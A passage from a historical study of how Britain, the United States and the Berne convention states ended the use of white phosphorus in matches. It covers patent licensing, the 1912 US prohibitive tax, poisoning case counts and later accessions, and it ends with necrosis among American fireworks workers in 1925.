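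Section 4 made the promise legally enforceable. Anyone who made matches, or proposed to, could petition the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, for a compulsory licence. The Board had to consult the Home Secretary and consider any objections from the patent holder or anyone else with an interest in the patent, such as an exclusive licensee. It could then order the holder to grant a licence "on such terms as the Board may think just", and the order had the same effect as a signed licence.

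The clause covered people who only proposed to make matches, so the existing firms could not use their patents to keep newcomers out. The clause did not cover safety matches or any process patented after the Act passed. The trade could rely only on the patent holders' promise for later inventions.

It is not known whether anyone ever petitioned the Board. A maker had little reason to do so when the holders were already offering licences for a nominal payment. The clause was probably more useful as a threat, since a holder who broke the agreement would have risked having the Board set the price.

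The industry became more concentrated despite the licences. In 1913 Bryant and May acquired a controlling interest in Moreland's. Ronaldshay had some reason to worry about combination, though the takeover alone does not show that the ban was responsible.

### Cases before and after the ban

The yearly figures below for 1900 to 1903 come from a table that Thomas Oliver published in 1904. The later figures come from ministers' statements and the chief inspector's report for 1908. Those for 1904, 1905 and 1909 are minimums.

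| Year | Cases | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 4 | 0 |
| 1901 | 4 | 0 |
| 1902 | 3 | 1 |
| 1903 | 0 | 0 |
| 1904 | 1 | 1 |
| 1905 | 3 | 2 |
| 1906 | 0 | 0 |
| 1907 | 1 | 1 |
| 1908 | 1 | Not stated |
| 1909, first three months | 2 | Not stated |
| 1910 to early March 1912 | 0 | 0 |

The official counts differ. The table has 16 cases from 1900 to 1907, while the Bureau of Labor gave 12, and Beauchamp acknowledged only five in the first five years of the special rules. He may have left out cases that arose before the rules took full effect. On any of these counts, the disease was already rare before the ban but had not disappeared. The two cases of early 1909 occurred at the same factory as the earlier ones, nine years after the Home Office introduced the special rules.

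In March 1912 the Home Secretary, Reginald McKenna, said that there had been no cases of phosphorus poisoning since 1909 (Hansard (1912)). This was a faster fall to zero than expected, since the disease often develops long after exposure. It may have happened because few people still worked with white phosphorus by 1909, but the figures covered only cases notified under the Factory Act and could have missed people who fell ill after leaving the trade.

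The ban also protected people who had never worked in a match factory. In 1906, when no match worker was known to have developed necrosis, six people in Britain died from phosphorus poisoning caused by matches. Five were children under three and one was a girl of twelve, according to an answer by Gladstone in Hansard (1908). Ministers said little about these deaths when defending the bill. Yet the deaths were a stronger argument for banning the match itself than anything that happened at Moreland's, because no factory rule could have prevented them.

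Neither the Act nor the convention covered the works that made the phosphorus, so the ban did not protect their workers. Oliver had noted in 1904 that necrosis was "not unknown" at the chemical works at Oldbury, near Birmingham.

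## The American patent release and prohibitive tax, 1909 to 1914

When the British ban took effect on 1 January 1910, American factories still made their ordinary matches with white phosphorus, and no state or federal law prohibited it. That month the Bureau of Labor published its survey of the factories, written by John B. Andrews, secretary of the American Association for Labor Legislation, which academic economists had founded in 1906.

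### How Andrews found the cases

In December 1908 and early 1909, Bureau agents visited 15 of the country's 16 match factories as part of a wider investigation of women's and children's work. Nobody visited the remaining factory, in Chico, California. The agents spoke mostly to managers and to workers on the premises, and found 16 definite cases of necrosis. Andrews had meanwhile started his own inquiry with a little money from the labour commissioners of Minnesota and Wisconsin. According to *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (Moss, 1994), the Bureau handed its investigation over to him, with $1,000 for expenses, as soon as its commissioner heard of his work.

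Andrews then visited workers and former workers in their homes around three of the factories and traced 82 cases. One small factory had had more than 20 serious cases in thirty years. Another had had 21, six of them in 1909. The third, among the most modern in the country, had had 40. Fifteen of those 40 people lost one or both jaws, and several died, one of them in June 1908. With cases from elsewhere, Andrews soon had records of more than 100.

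These totals cover about three decades, so they do not give an annual rate. But two factories had at least eight serious cases in 1909, while the whole British trade, under strict rules, had recorded one in 1908. Andrews's records disproved some American manufacturers' claim that the disease had not been serious for twenty years.

People were afraid to talk at the factory, and many were afraid even at home. Some told Andrews that they had heard of only one case and then, on reflection, named half a dozen. Workers who fell ill often left without telling even their closest friends at the bench why. Women who had since married were hard to trace under their new names, and some were ashamed of having worked in a match factory. Local doctors knew little. One physician was treating a very serious case without knowing which kind of phosphorus the factory used. Several dentists had found nothing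 to read about the disease and admitted that they were experimenting.

The dentist of the largest match company, almost certainly Diamond, said that the company had had no bad cases for four years. Moss reports that Henry Farnam, a Yale economist and a leader of the Association, wrote in 1916 that Diamond's dentist had apparently overlooked cases to keep his position. Farnam had been on the other side of the argument, so his word alone is not conclusive. However, the modern factory with 40 cases was probably Diamond's, because it had had the same owner since 1880, the year Diamond was organised.

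The 15 factories reported that they usually employed 3,591 people: 2,024 men, 1,253 women and 314 children under 16. (The figure of 3,383 given earlier comes from payrolls on a particular date.) Of all employees, 65 per cent worked in the fumes, as did 83 per cent of the children.

Good management did not prevent the disease. Andrews visited several factories whose owner was proud, largely with reason, of its spending on workers' health, but he found no notices warning of the danger. Air pipes provided general ventilation in the packing rooms, but nothing drew off the fumes that rose visibly from the packers' benches. Workers kept their lunches in the washroom and drank water where they packed. Andrews's figures do not support the description of the fumes as a feature of "small and poorly managed factories" in *The Tortured History of the Match* (2009), an extract from a history that Diamond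 published in 1928.

### A safe match that cost less than 5 per cent more

Four or five years before Andrews's report, an American company put thousands of boxes of a harmless strike-anywhere match on the market. It advertised them as a new discovery inside the boxes of its ordinary matches. Andrews tested some surviving matches and found that they still struck perfectly on wood and cloth. He took this to disprove the claim that such matches could not work in the American climate. A factory superintendent who regretted that the company had dropped them told Andrews that "there was a great satisfaction in working without a lot of poison around."

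The public did not know how dangerous the ordinary match was to make, so it did not ask for the new one. The new match also cost slightly more, and the company withdrew it. The company's president later put the extra cost at less than 5 per cent. Andrews concluded that many manufacturers would gladly change, but that competition was too strong for any of them to take on even this small extra cost alone.

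The Bureau of Labor left the company's name blank. Diamond is the obvious candidate because it held the American patent on sesquisulphide matches. But according to the label on the boxes, the matches contained no phosphorus, which would be untrue of sesquisulphide matches. Either the company used another recipe or the label was wrong.

The 5 per cent figure also needs some caution. It came from one manufacturer, without a breakdown, and the company's president already wanted a law, so he would have had reason to make the cost look small. It may also leave out royalties, which a firm that did not own the patent would have had to pay. Still, nobody in the trade seems to have offered Andrews a higher figure. On a box that sold for 5 cents, an extra 5 per cent would come to a quarter of a cent.

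European makers had resisted bans largely because they feared losing exports, but American makers exported very little. In 1908 the United States exported $68,426 worth of its own matches, about 1 per cent of the $5.6 million worth that its factories had produced in 1905, and imported $220,708 worth. A national ban that covered imports would therefore have put American makers on equal terms with their competitors almost everywhere they sold matches, without a treaty. But neither the states nor Congress seemed able to pass a ban.

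### Why Congress used a tax

Factory law was left to the states, but a match factory in any state could sell throughout the country. Moss argues that no state wanted to act first for fear of driving the industry out. He calls this "degenerative competition", in which states keep their laws lax because their businesses compete with those of other states.

A state ban also had a legal weakness that the European bans lacked. The Constitution gives Congress authority over trade between the states, so a state that banned white phosphorus in its own factories might have been unable to keep out poisonous matches from other states. Its makers would then have borne the extra cost even in their home market.

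Fear of losing business was probably not the whole explanation. When the agents visited, only Ohio had a rule specifically for match factories, and that rule just restricted the employment of children. In another state, the chief factory inspector and his chief clerk did not know that they had two match factories to inspect, so officials there had evidently never considered the question. The factories also could not move as easily as Moss's argument might suggest, since their owners had placed them close to timber and convenient transport. But a ban could still hurt a state if its factories stayed and lost sales.

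Congress could not directly forbid the use of white phosphorus. The Supreme Court then read the Constitution as allowing the federal government to regulate trade between states but not production within one. The Court had applied this distinction to sugar refining in an 1895 monopoly case. Congress might have tried to stop the matches from crossing state lines, but a factory could still have supplied its own state.

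Miles Dawson, who wrote the campaign's legal brief, recommended using the power to tax and explained his reasoning to Andrews in a letter of 17 May 1910. Moss cites three Supreme Court decisions relevant to the argument.

| Decision | What the Court held |
|---|---|
| *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) | A state could not tax a federal bank, because the power to tax involves the power to destroy |
| *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869) | Congress could put a 10 per cent tax on notes issued by state banks, although the tax drove them out of circulation |
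| *McCray v. United States* (1904) | Congress could tax margarine coloured to look like butter at 10 cents a pound, and the Court would not examine its motives |

The margarine case was the closest precedent. Congress had taxed uncoloured margarine at only a quarter of a cent a pound, far less than the coloured kind, which it clearly meant to suppress. If the Court would not question Congress's motive for that tax, it was unlikely to do so for a tax on poisonous matches.

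Moss also connects Dawson's letter with an 1890 decision on the scope of treaties. Dawson had presumably considered whether the United States could ban the matches by joining the Berne convention. The British had assumed in 1906 that the American constitution ruled this out. The reformers chose the tax, which the courts had already tested.

Congress had taxed matches before, requiring a one-cent stamp on each ordinary small box from the Civil War until 1883. The government gave discounts to manufacturers who bought stamps in quantity and sixty days' credit to those who could offer security. Small makers could not compete on those terms. The Bureau of Labor blames the stamp tax for turning a trade that people could carry on at home into a monopoly. The number of factories fell from 75 in 1870 to 37 in 1880, and to 16 by 1909. When Congress removed the tax, the retail price in Baltimore immediately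 fell by one and a half times the amount of the tax. Small manufacturers had some reason to be wary of a new match tax supported by the largest company.

The Association drafted a bill in 1910, and John J. Esch, a congressman from Wisconsin, introduced it. He later told the House that he had done so at the reformers' request. President Taft recommended a heavy federal tax in his annual message to Congress that December.

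### How Diamond gave up the patent

Before Andrews's report appeared, the owner of the sesquisulphide patent had offered in writing to let other manufacturers use the process on equal terms if the law prohibited white phosphorus. Two other large makers, one in Ohio and one in Pennsylvania, said they would be glad to comply with a uniform law.

Diamond offered to give up its advantage only if everyone had to change, a condition similar to the one Belgian makers had attached to a ban in 1895. According to Farnam, the company had begun to cooperate only after the Association documented necrosis among Diamond's workers, which the company had previously denied.

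Other manufacturers had good reason to fear a monopoly. Once a prohibitive tax was in force, anyone selling strike-anywhere matches would probably need Diamond's patent. Diamond would set the terms, and "equal terms" might mean that every small firm paid the same royalty to its largest competitor. Besides covering the recipe, the licence Diamond drew up also required licensees to pack their matches in a very specific way, ostensibly for safety.

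The independent makers agreed to it anyway. At a congressional hearing, a committee member asked their representative whether they had thought it a sound business proposition or had felt compelled to agree. Moss quotes the reply as "Through fear of impending legislation." By making a law likely, the reformers had strengthened Diamond's bargaining position against its rivals, because a firm that refused the licence could be left with no legal way to make its main product at a profit.

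The House Committee on Ways and Means, which deals with taxes, held hearings on 16 December 1910 and 20 January 1911. The Monthly Catalog, an index of government publications, lists three successive bills before the committee in its entry *White phosphorus matches*. Meanwhile, Diamond changed its terms. Its president, Edward Stettinius, wrote to the independent makers on 11 December, and a revised licence followed on 22 December.

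This did not settle the matter. Diamond next assigned the patent to trustees, presumably so that a competitor would no longer decide who got a licence. The committee later printed the deed with the evidence. The trustees then wrote to Taft asking him to call on Diamond to abandon the patent altogether. Taft did so publicly, and the company surrendered its rights on 28 January 1911. The Commissioner of Patents certified the cancellation. From then on, any American manufacturer could use sesquisulphide without a licence or royalty.

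The British settlement of 1908 had not gone so far, since the patent holders kept their rights. The United States had no equivalent of the Board of Trade to decide what a fair licence was, which may be why the American makers would not trust a licence.

Popular accounts simplify the story. The non-poisonous match was a French invention, and the French state factories had been using it for about twelve years by 1910. *Lucifers*, a short piece on a website about matches, states instead that Diamond invented it that year and released the rights a year later. *Progressive Ideas*, an official Department of Labor history of workplace safety, avoids this mistake but says that the company "generously waived its exclusive rights", without mentioning the conditional offer, the licence or the president's request.

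Diamond's sacrifice was smaller than it may seem. American patents then lasted seventeen years, so one dating from the late 1890s would have expired in about 1915. By giving it up early, the company lost a few years of possible royalties and some power over its rivals. In return, it removed the strongest objection to a law it supported and won much praise soon after Andrews had exposed the disease in the trade. It also went further than its original offer, which depended on a law, by giving up the patent more than fourteen months before Congress passed one.

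For more than a year, any American maker could use the safe recipe free of charge, yet the reformers still thought a tax necessary, and Congress agreed. The safe match still had other extra costs, so a maker who switched alone might have lost sales. Some firms may have switched in 1911 without waiting for the law, but the free patent did not end the use of white phosphorus by itself. Its main effect was to make the tax acceptable to the independent manufacturers.

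### The Act of 9 April 1912

The bill did not pass at the first attempt. Esch was still explaining its history to the House on 27 February 1911, a few days before that Congress ended. The committee held another hearing in January 1912 and reported in favour of a new bill on 11 March. Voteview, a database of congressional votes, lists William Hughes, a New Jersey Democrat, as its sponsor and records that the House passed it on 28 March by 162 votes to 31. The Senate debated it on 3 April, and it became law on 9 April, though it is still often called the Esch Act.

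The U.S. Congress's *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912) set the tax at 2 cents per hundred matches. The act's definition of white phosphorus excluded its non-poisonous forms and compounds, so the tax did not apply to sesquisulphide matches or safety matches.

The rate was far higher than it needed to be to make the safe match cheaper. A box of 500 to 1,000 matches then sold for about 5 cents. On a box of 1,000, the tax was 20 cents:

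1,000 matches ÷ 100 × 2 cents = 20 cents.

If the manufacturer passed on the whole tax, the 5-cent box of white phosphorus matches would cost 25 cents. A box of the same size made with sesquisulphide would cost about 5¼ cents, even if sesquisulphide added a full 5 per cent to the retail price. The tax was about eighty times the extra cost that had kept manufacturers from changing. A tax of half a cent a box would have been enough to make white phosphorus matches the more expensive kind, but some buyers might have gone on paying it, while hardly anyone would pay 25 cents a box.

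The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, so the tax could not apply to matches that American factories sent abroad. But Congress used its power over foreign trade to ban both imports and exports of white phosphorus matches, even though it could only tax them within the country. The export ban went further than the Swedish and Norwegian laws, which applied only to the home market.

Later accounts disagree about when the different parts of the law began. A federal study of the disease, Ward (1926), in *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*, puts the import and export bans six months too late. The statute gives these dates:

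| Provision | Date in the statute | Date given by Ward |
|---|---|---|
| Import ban | 1 January 1913 | 1 July 1913 |
| Registration and other general rules for makers | 1 July 1913 | Not given |
| Export ban | After 1 January 1914 | 1 July 1914 |
| Tax on sales and removals by makers | 1 January 1915 | 1 July 1913, on matches made after that date |

The last section of the Act brings the law into force on 1 July 1913 but delays its application to manufacturers' sales and to removals from the factory for another eighteen months. The Treasury read this to mean that nobody had to pay the tax until January 1915. American manufacturers therefore had nearly three years from the signing of the Act to change their process and sell their old stock, much longer than the one year Parliament had given British manufacturers.

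Foreign makers had less than nine months to comply. Every shipment of matches to the United States, including safety matches, needed a certificate from the government of the country of origin stating that the matches contained no white phosphorus. Without one, the importer had to provide a bond and produce the certificate within six months. American customs law still contains the ban, and *19 C.F.R. § 12.34* includes a form for the foreign official to sign that refers to the Act of 1912.

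A manufacturer who kept making white phosphorus matches had to register, give a bond of at least $1,000, pack the matches in fixed quantities and put a cancelled stamp on every package. Selling without stamps could bring a fine of up to $1,000 and two years in prison. A maker who tried to defraud the government of the tax would forfeit the factory, its machinery and its raw materials.

The Treasury added further requirements in *Regulations Concerning White Phosphorus Matches Under Internal-Revenue Law* (United States Internal Revenue, 1913). A company could not make taxed and untaxed matches with the same machinery, and if it made both in one building, it had to separate the two operations with solid floor-to-ceiling walls. It had to hang a sign over the main entrance, in letters at least four inches high, identifying it as a manufacturer of white phosphorus matches. The bond had to cover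 the tax on thirty days' production at full capacity. For example, a hypothetical factory able to make 10 million matches a day would have incurred $2,000 a day in tax and needed a $60,000 bond.

These regulations also gave the federal government access to match factories. Every match manufacturer, whatever its paste, had to file a sworn list of materials and supply samples. The Surgeon General, the head of the federal health service, was to have matches bought in ordinary shops and tested in a government laboratory. If a manufacturer used white phosphorus, federal officers could inspect the works and conduct medical examinations of the employees. Congress could not have ordered such inspections under a factory law, but it could authorise them as a way of finding out who owed a tax.

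### Federalism, business and the power to tax

David Moss's 1994 article approaches the episode differently from the historian R. Alton Lee's *The Eradication of Phossy Jaw: A Unique Development of the Federal Police Power* (1966). As its title indicates, Lee's article is about how Congress came to use the police power against a factory disease. This is the power to protect public health, safety and morals, which American law had generally left to the states.

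Moss focuses more on why the country needed such a roundabout method. He writes that nearly all interested parties, including the manufacturers, supported abolition, and that the federal system was the obstacle. He compares the states' position to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does best by holding back although all would gain by acting together. In his view, the law came from an alliance in which the reformers needed the companies' cooperation and the companies relied on the reformers to take the initiative.

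Moss's explanation fits the manufacturers' behaviour very well. Diamond offered its patent on condition that a law was passed, two large competitors said they wanted a uniform rule, and a company that had tried to sell a safe match on its own had given up. None of this would make sense if they had simply wanted to keep using white phosphorus. Moss also presents Diamond as neither a benefactor nor the originator of the whole scheme. The company did not start the campaign, and the licence it first proposed would have kept some control over its rivals.

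The evidence on the states is thinner. No state with a match factory is known to have rejected a ban out of fear for its industry, and the inspector who had never heard of his two factories suggests that neglect played a part. Wisconsin's conduct is at least consistent with Moss's account. The state had one of the factories that Andrews studied most closely, and its labour commissioner had helped to pay for the inquiry. Yet the Wisconsin Legislature's *An Act to create section 1636b of the statutes* (1913), which prohibited making or selling white phosphorus "parlor matches", dates from May 1913, thirteen months after Congress acted. By then Wisconsin's match makers had nothing to lose from a state ban.

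Lee's word "unique" needs qualification. Congress had already used taxes to suppress bank notes and coloured margarine, and the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax law on opium in 1919. But those laws did not deal with working conditions, and when Congress tried to discourage child labour with a tax, the Court struck the law down in 1922. The match tax was unusual because it used the taxing power to protect factory workers and survived. It may have survived partly because the manufacturers who supported it had no reason to challenge it in court.

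Lee's account of how Congress was able to act is compatible with Moss's account of why it had to and why the match trade let it. Moss better explains what made the phosphorus ban possible, because the taxing power had been available since at least 1869 and nobody had used it against white phosphorus. The new factors after 1909 were Andrews's cases, a substitute that had already worked in American factories, and a patent owner willing to share it.

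### Output, prices and cases after the law

American factories had reportedly stopped making white phosphorus matches by 1 July 1913, eighteen months before they would have had to pay the tax. If so, the tax achieved its purpose while raising little or no money from them. Manufacturers had little reason to register, post a bond and hang up a sign to make a product they would soon be unable to sell.

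*Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996), a review in an industrial hygiene journal, credits the end of the disease in the American match industry to the tax and the availability of sesquisulphide. It also notes that chemists soon developed a quick test to tell white phosphorus from the harmless materials, which made the law easier to enforce. The United States has no good yearly count of cases from before or after the Act, so nobody can measure the decline there as they can in Britain. Andrews had found his cases by going door to door, and official records had missed most of them.

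The Act covered only matches, so fireworks makers could still use the white phosphorus that Congress had taxed out of match factories. Ward investigated after necrosis appeared among people who made fireworks and people who extracted phosphorus. In 1925 three of the country's 57 fireworks factories were using white phosphorus. Their products also poisoned children, who mistook the small lozenges for sweets and swallowed them. Louisiana had banned the sale of these products, but federal law had not.

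The effect on prices is hard to establish. If the 5 per cent estimate was right, the change should have added no more than a fraction of a cent to a box, and shops may have absorbed it. The First World War soon obscured any such difference by raising the price of potash, which match makers needed for the chlorate in the head. The best Japanese matches rose from $12 or $13 a case before the war to as much as $23.50 in March 1917.

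The independent makers' fear that Diamond would dominate the trade eventually came true after Diamond began buying its main competitors in 1928, starting with the Ohio Match Company. The sesquisulphide patent would have expired by then even if Diamond had kept it, so these purchases had little to do with the terms on which the trade had given up white phosphorus.

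## Accessions from 1909 to 1936 and the part played by the ILO

The United States got rid of white phosphorus matches without ever joining the Berne convention. Other governments were slow to join. In the six years after Britain joined in December 1908, the only new members were Spain, South Africa, New Zealand, Norway, Canada and Italy, which had signed in 1906 but ratified late. No country joined in the next five years, but 22 more did between 30 December 1919 and October 1936.

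| State or territory | Joined | Bound from |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 29 October 1909 | 29 October 1914 |
| South Africa | 6 December 1910 | 3 May 1914 |
| New Zealand | 27 November 1911 | 27 November 1916 |
| Norway | 10 July 1914 | 10 July 1919 |
| Canada | 20 September 1914 | 20 September 1919 |
| India | 30 December 1919 | 30 December 1924 |
| Australia | 30 December 1919 | 30 December 1924 |
| Sweden | 10 April 1920 | 10 April 1925 |
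| Poland | 14 January 1921 | 14 January 1926 |
| Austria | 23 March 1921 | 23 March 1926 |
| Czechoslovakia | 12 April 1921 | 12 April 1926 |
| Romania | 21 July 1921 | 21 July 1926 |
| Danzig | 23 August 1921 | 23 August 1926 |
| Finland | 13 October 1921 | 13 October 1926 |
| Japan | 14 October 1921 | 14 October 1926 |
| Belgium | 8 December 1922 | 8 December 1927 |
| Estonia | 2 February 1923 | 2 February 1928 |
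| China | 6 December 1923 | 6 December 1928 |
| Hungary | 19 November 1925 | 19 November 1930 |
| Bulgaria | 1 November 1926 | 1 November 1931 |
| Morocco (French zone) | 5 July 1927 | 5 July 1932 |
| Yugoslavia | 24 December 1929 | 24 December 1934 |
| Egypt | 7 April 1932 | 7 April 1937 |
| Turkey | 17 February 1933 | 17 February 1938 |
| Persia (Iran) | 5 June 1933 | 5 June 1938 |
| Chile | 28 January 1936 | 28 January 1941 |
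| Argentina | 16 October 1936 | 16 October 1941 |

Most of these dates come from the Verdragenbank, which lists 21 of the 22 later accessions. It omits the Free City of Danzig, which appears in Tractatenblad's *Internationaal Verdrag nopens het verbod van het gebruik van witte (gele) phosphorus* (1969). The Tractatenblad list is a good check on the count because it follows the notices sent to the members by the Swiss Federal Council, the treaty's depositary. The online register also omits New Zealand, whose date comes from the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *International Convention for the Prohibition of the Use of White (Yellow) Phosphorous*, an entry in the country's treaty register.

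Two of the official dates look wrong. Given the five-year delay for acceding states, the convention should have bound South Africa from December 1915, not May 1914. The 1969 list also gives 28 December 1913 as the date the convention took effect for the six original members, but that was Britain's date. The Dutch and New Zealand online registers both give 1 January 1912.

Eight of the 22 later members, seven states and the Free City of Danzig, had emerged from the First World War. Three others, India, Australia and Morocco, joined through a British or French declaration. Of the six governments that declined to sign in 1906, only Portugal's never joined, if Austria and Hungary count as successors to Austria-Hungary.

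### The colonies

Britain's letter of accession, published by its foreign ministry (FCDO, 1909), covered only the United Kingdom. Between January 1910 and February 1911, the government then extended the convention to 16 colonies and protectorates, including Cyprus, Nigeria, Uganda, the Gold Coast and Fiji. France also extended it to Madagascar, French West Africa and Tunis.

The Netherlands gave notice for the Dutch East Indies in March 1910, and the ban took effect there five years later. This closed one of the larger gaps left by the treaty's exclusion of colonies and left British India as the most important colonial market outside the convention.

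### The ILO recommendation of 1919

After the war, the peace conference continued the International Association's work on labour treaties. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, the conference set up a commission on labour legislation, whose proposals became the part of the Treaty of Versailles that founded the ILO. The treaty also set the agenda of the first International Labour Conference. In the text published by the US State Department, the fifth item is the "extension and application" of the two Berne conventions.

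The delegates who met in Washington that autumn replaced the Berne convention on night work with a new one but left the convention on phosphorus as it was. They also adopted the White Phosphorus Recommendation, which asked the ILO's members to join the phosphorus convention if they had not already done so. Graczyk (2026) explains in *Chemicals and the World of Work* that the recommendation has no ILO convention attached and deals only with matches.

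An ILO recommendation is not binding. Members had to put it before their parliament or another competent authority, which could reject it. But a government that followed the white phosphorus recommendation took on a binding duty, because it joined the Berne Convention, which already banned manufacture, imports and sales. States that were already party to the Convention did not have to ratify anything new. If the ILO had written its own phosphorus convention, some states might have joined only the old treaty and others only the new one.

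The Office, the ILO's permanent staff, published lists of the countries that had joined. Ward took her list from the Director's report for 1925, which also covered countries outside the treaty. Argentina and Greece had adopted measures with the same content, and the Chilean government had asked its congress in 1923 to approve the convention. Chile and Argentina joined in 1936, but Greece never did. The list, at least as Ward gives it, is incomplete because it leaves out Sweden, Austria, Romania and Australia. Even so, it gave the convention some of the central reporting that the treaty lacked.

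The New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (March 1924) said the recommendation had given the treaty "a great fillip". It reported that ten countries had ratified before the war and that 13 had since followed the recommendation. Both figures match the Dutch list if the first excludes the British dominions.

It is less certain that all 13 joined because of the recommendation. The declarations for India and Australia came only about a month after the conference, so Britain had probably been considering them already. Finland had banned white phosphorus in its match factories almost fifty years earlier and gave up little by joining. The Dutch list's entry for Hungary cites an article of the Treaty of Trianon, the country's peace treaty with the Allies, which suggests that the peace settlement played a part in its accession. The recommendation more plausibly influenced countries like Japan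 and China, which had ignored the treaty for fifteen years or more.

### The large exporters join

Before the war the convention hardly affected the export trade. *Trademarks as “Global Merchants of Skill”* (da Silva Lopes and Tomita, 2022), a study of the Japanese match industry, gives the leading countries' exports in 1912–13 in cases of 50 gross boxes.

| Exporter | Cases, 1912–13 | Joined the convention |
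|---|---|---|
| Japan | 823,000 | October 1921 |
| Sweden | 389,000 | April 1920 |
| Belgium | 113,000 | December 1922 |
| Austria-Hungary | 87,000 | Austria and Czechoslovakia 1921, Hungary 1925 |
| Norway | 68,000 | July 1914 |
| Russia and Finland | 38,000 | Finland 1921; Russia never |
| Italy | 37,000 | July 1910 |
| Britain | 24,000 | December 1908 |
| Germany | 13,000 | June 1908 |
| Netherlands | 13,000 | September 1908 |
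| Denmark | 2,000 | March 1908 |

The countries that had joined by the end of 1913 exported less than 6 per cent of these matches. Ten years later, nearly all the exports came from countries that had promised to ban white phosphorus. However, the figures cover every kind of match, including Sweden's exports, which were mostly safety matches. The figures therefore show which countries dominated the trade, but not which ones still sold white phosphorus matches.

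Sweden's 1901 law had allowed the production of white phosphorus matches for export. Sweden's accession ended this production by April 1925 at the latest. Norway's similar exemption had to end by July 1919.

The Swedish match industry had changed a good deal since the country's politicians argued about exports in the 1890s. Seven large firms merged in 1903, and in 1917 the whole industry combined in the Swedish Match Company under Ivar Kreuger. The company was already strong in safety matches and was buying competitors abroad, so it probably had little reason to defend a small, old-fashioned line of white phosphorus matches.

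Belgium joined fourteen months after Japan. The Belgian government had told parliament that it was staying out partly because Japan had not joined, and the order of the two accessions is consistent with that.

### Japan

Japan's exports of 823,000 cases came to about 5.9 billion boxes:

823,000 cases × 50 gross × 144 boxes = 5,925,600,000 boxes.

That was more than all the other exporters in the table shipped combined. The industry was only about forty years old. Makoto Shimizu, a former samurai, opened a trial factory in Tokyo in 1875 and taught his methods to other samurai who had lost their positions. Starting a match business took little capital, and some early workshops were in prisons. By 1915 the industry employed 21,357 people, according to Japanese statistics in the United States Tobacco Journal's *Tariff Commission Investigates Match Industry*. This was about five times the British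 workforce of 1897. Women and girls made up 73 per cent of the Japanese workforce.

The same article reports that most of the work was done in workers' homes, with parents and children helping, but it does not specify which tasks. A family that packed matches might have handled phosphorus all day, while one that only made boxes would not have touched it. If the official total counted only factory workers, more people could have been exposed than it suggests. Japan's factory rules would have been very hard to enforce in private homes.

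China was Japan's main market, and India was the main place where Japanese and Swedish makers competed directly. During the war the Swedes could not get shipping space from Europe, and Japan took almost the whole Indian trade. Its makers also sold in south-east Asia, often through Hong Kong. In 1906 the convention did not cover any of these markets, since China and Britain had not signed it and it did not automatically extend to French or Dutch colonies. Joining would therefore have raised Japanese makers' costs without helping them in their main markets.

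Japanese manufacturers could make matches without white phosphorus when a customer required it. Japanese match exports to the United States rose from $22,797 in 1914 to $890,374 in 1917, and every shipment needed a certificate that it contained no white phosphorus. Unless many of the certificates were false, Japan had factories producing such matches in large quantities several years before it joined the treaty. American tests found these matches inferior to American and Scandinavian ones and more likely to cause a fire.

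Japan's accession of October 1921 did not apply to Korea, Taiwan, the Japanese part of Sakhalin, or Kwantung, the territory Japan leased in southern Manchuria. The convention allowed these exclusions. Unless local law forbade it, a Japanese firm could therefore move production of white phosphorus matches to Korea or Kwantung without breaching the convention.

The accession shows only that Japan had to change its law by October 1926. Japan may have acted sooner, as Britain did when it banned the matches almost four years before its own deadline. How well the Japanese ban worked is harder to establish. Japan's match industry had many small makers and home workers, much like Switzerland's, where the first ban had driven production into people's houses. But da Silva Lopes and Tomita found that Japanese makers registered trademarks for all the matches they exported. An importer who found white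 phosphorus in a box could therefore tell who had made it, which must have made cheating riskier in foreign markets than at home.

### India and China

India had only six match factories in 1910. They were short of capital and made low-quality, expensive matches, and India imported most of the matches it used. A ban would therefore have cost Indian makers almost nothing. Britain could have included India when it brought in the smaller colonies in 1910, and its reasons for waiting are not clear. It may have worried about depriving poor buyers of cheap matches.

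Indian match production grew quickly from the early 1920s and by the early 1930s supplied most of the country's needs. The convention bound India from the end of 1924, so most of this growth took place under the ban on white phosphorus. Unlike Belgian and Swiss makers, Indian makers did not have to give up an established process.

India's government also prohibited the sale of "sulfur matches", which Japanese factories were making for the Indian market, and a number of the factories switched to matches without sulphur. Da Silva Lopes and Tomita describe this as a ban on sulphur, separate from the ban on white phosphorus. The switch suggests that Japanese makers would rather change their product than lose Indian customers.

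China also began as an importer of matches. Its own industry developed after 1908, when the first boycott of Japanese goods encouraged Chinese investors to open factories, though these still used Japanese softwood. Japanese firms owned some of the factories. The largest in 1910, at Hankow, was a branch of the Japanese firm Ransho. Further boycotts reduced Japanese match exports to China, which collapsed in 1928 because of new Chinese trade barriers.

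The convention bound Japan two years before it bound China. A Japanese owner with a Chinese branch could have continued making white phosphorus matches there until December 1928, if Chinese law allowed it. The Peking government that joined the treaty in 1923 controlled only part of the country, so its accession is weak evidence of what happened in the factories. Home workers in either country may also have kept using white phosphorus illegally, as Swiss workers had in 1881.

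### Phosphorus poisoning outside the match trade

The treaty did not restrict other uses of white phosphorus. In the spring and summer of 1925, American investigators visited the only three fireworks factories in the country that used it. Ward's report includes case histories of necrosis from all three and from a plant that prepared phosphorus.

The fireworks were paper-covered discs about an inch across, with names like "spit-devil" and "son-of-a-gun". They exploded repeatedly and jumped about when someone stamped on them. The first American patents for them date from 1904. The three factories began making them in 1905, about 1909 and about 1918, the last after Congress had taxed white phosphorus out of the match trade. The explosive mixture was similar to that of an old match head and contained white phosphorus, potassium chlorate and gum arabic. The samples that chemists analysed had between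 4 and 6.5 per cent phosphorus.

The work was also much like match making. In the oldest process, which one factory still used, women spooned the paste into moulds and folded tissue paper around each disc by hand. Because they were paid by the piece, they often bent close over the paste to work faster. Only one factory had an exhaust system. None posted a warning about chronic poisoning, and one manager said he had not known the work was dangerous until a girl developed necrosis after a tooth extraction and died.

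Higher pay kept some people working with phosphorus. At one plant, women in the phosphorus department averaged $27.50 a week, compared with $15.50 to $19 in other departments. In one factory, workers still being treated for necrosis said they would go back the next day if the doctor let them.

The investigators counted 71 people working with phosphorus in the three factories. Twenty had been doing so for a month or less and only ten for three years or more. Since the disease usually took years to appear, the cases so far probably understated the danger.

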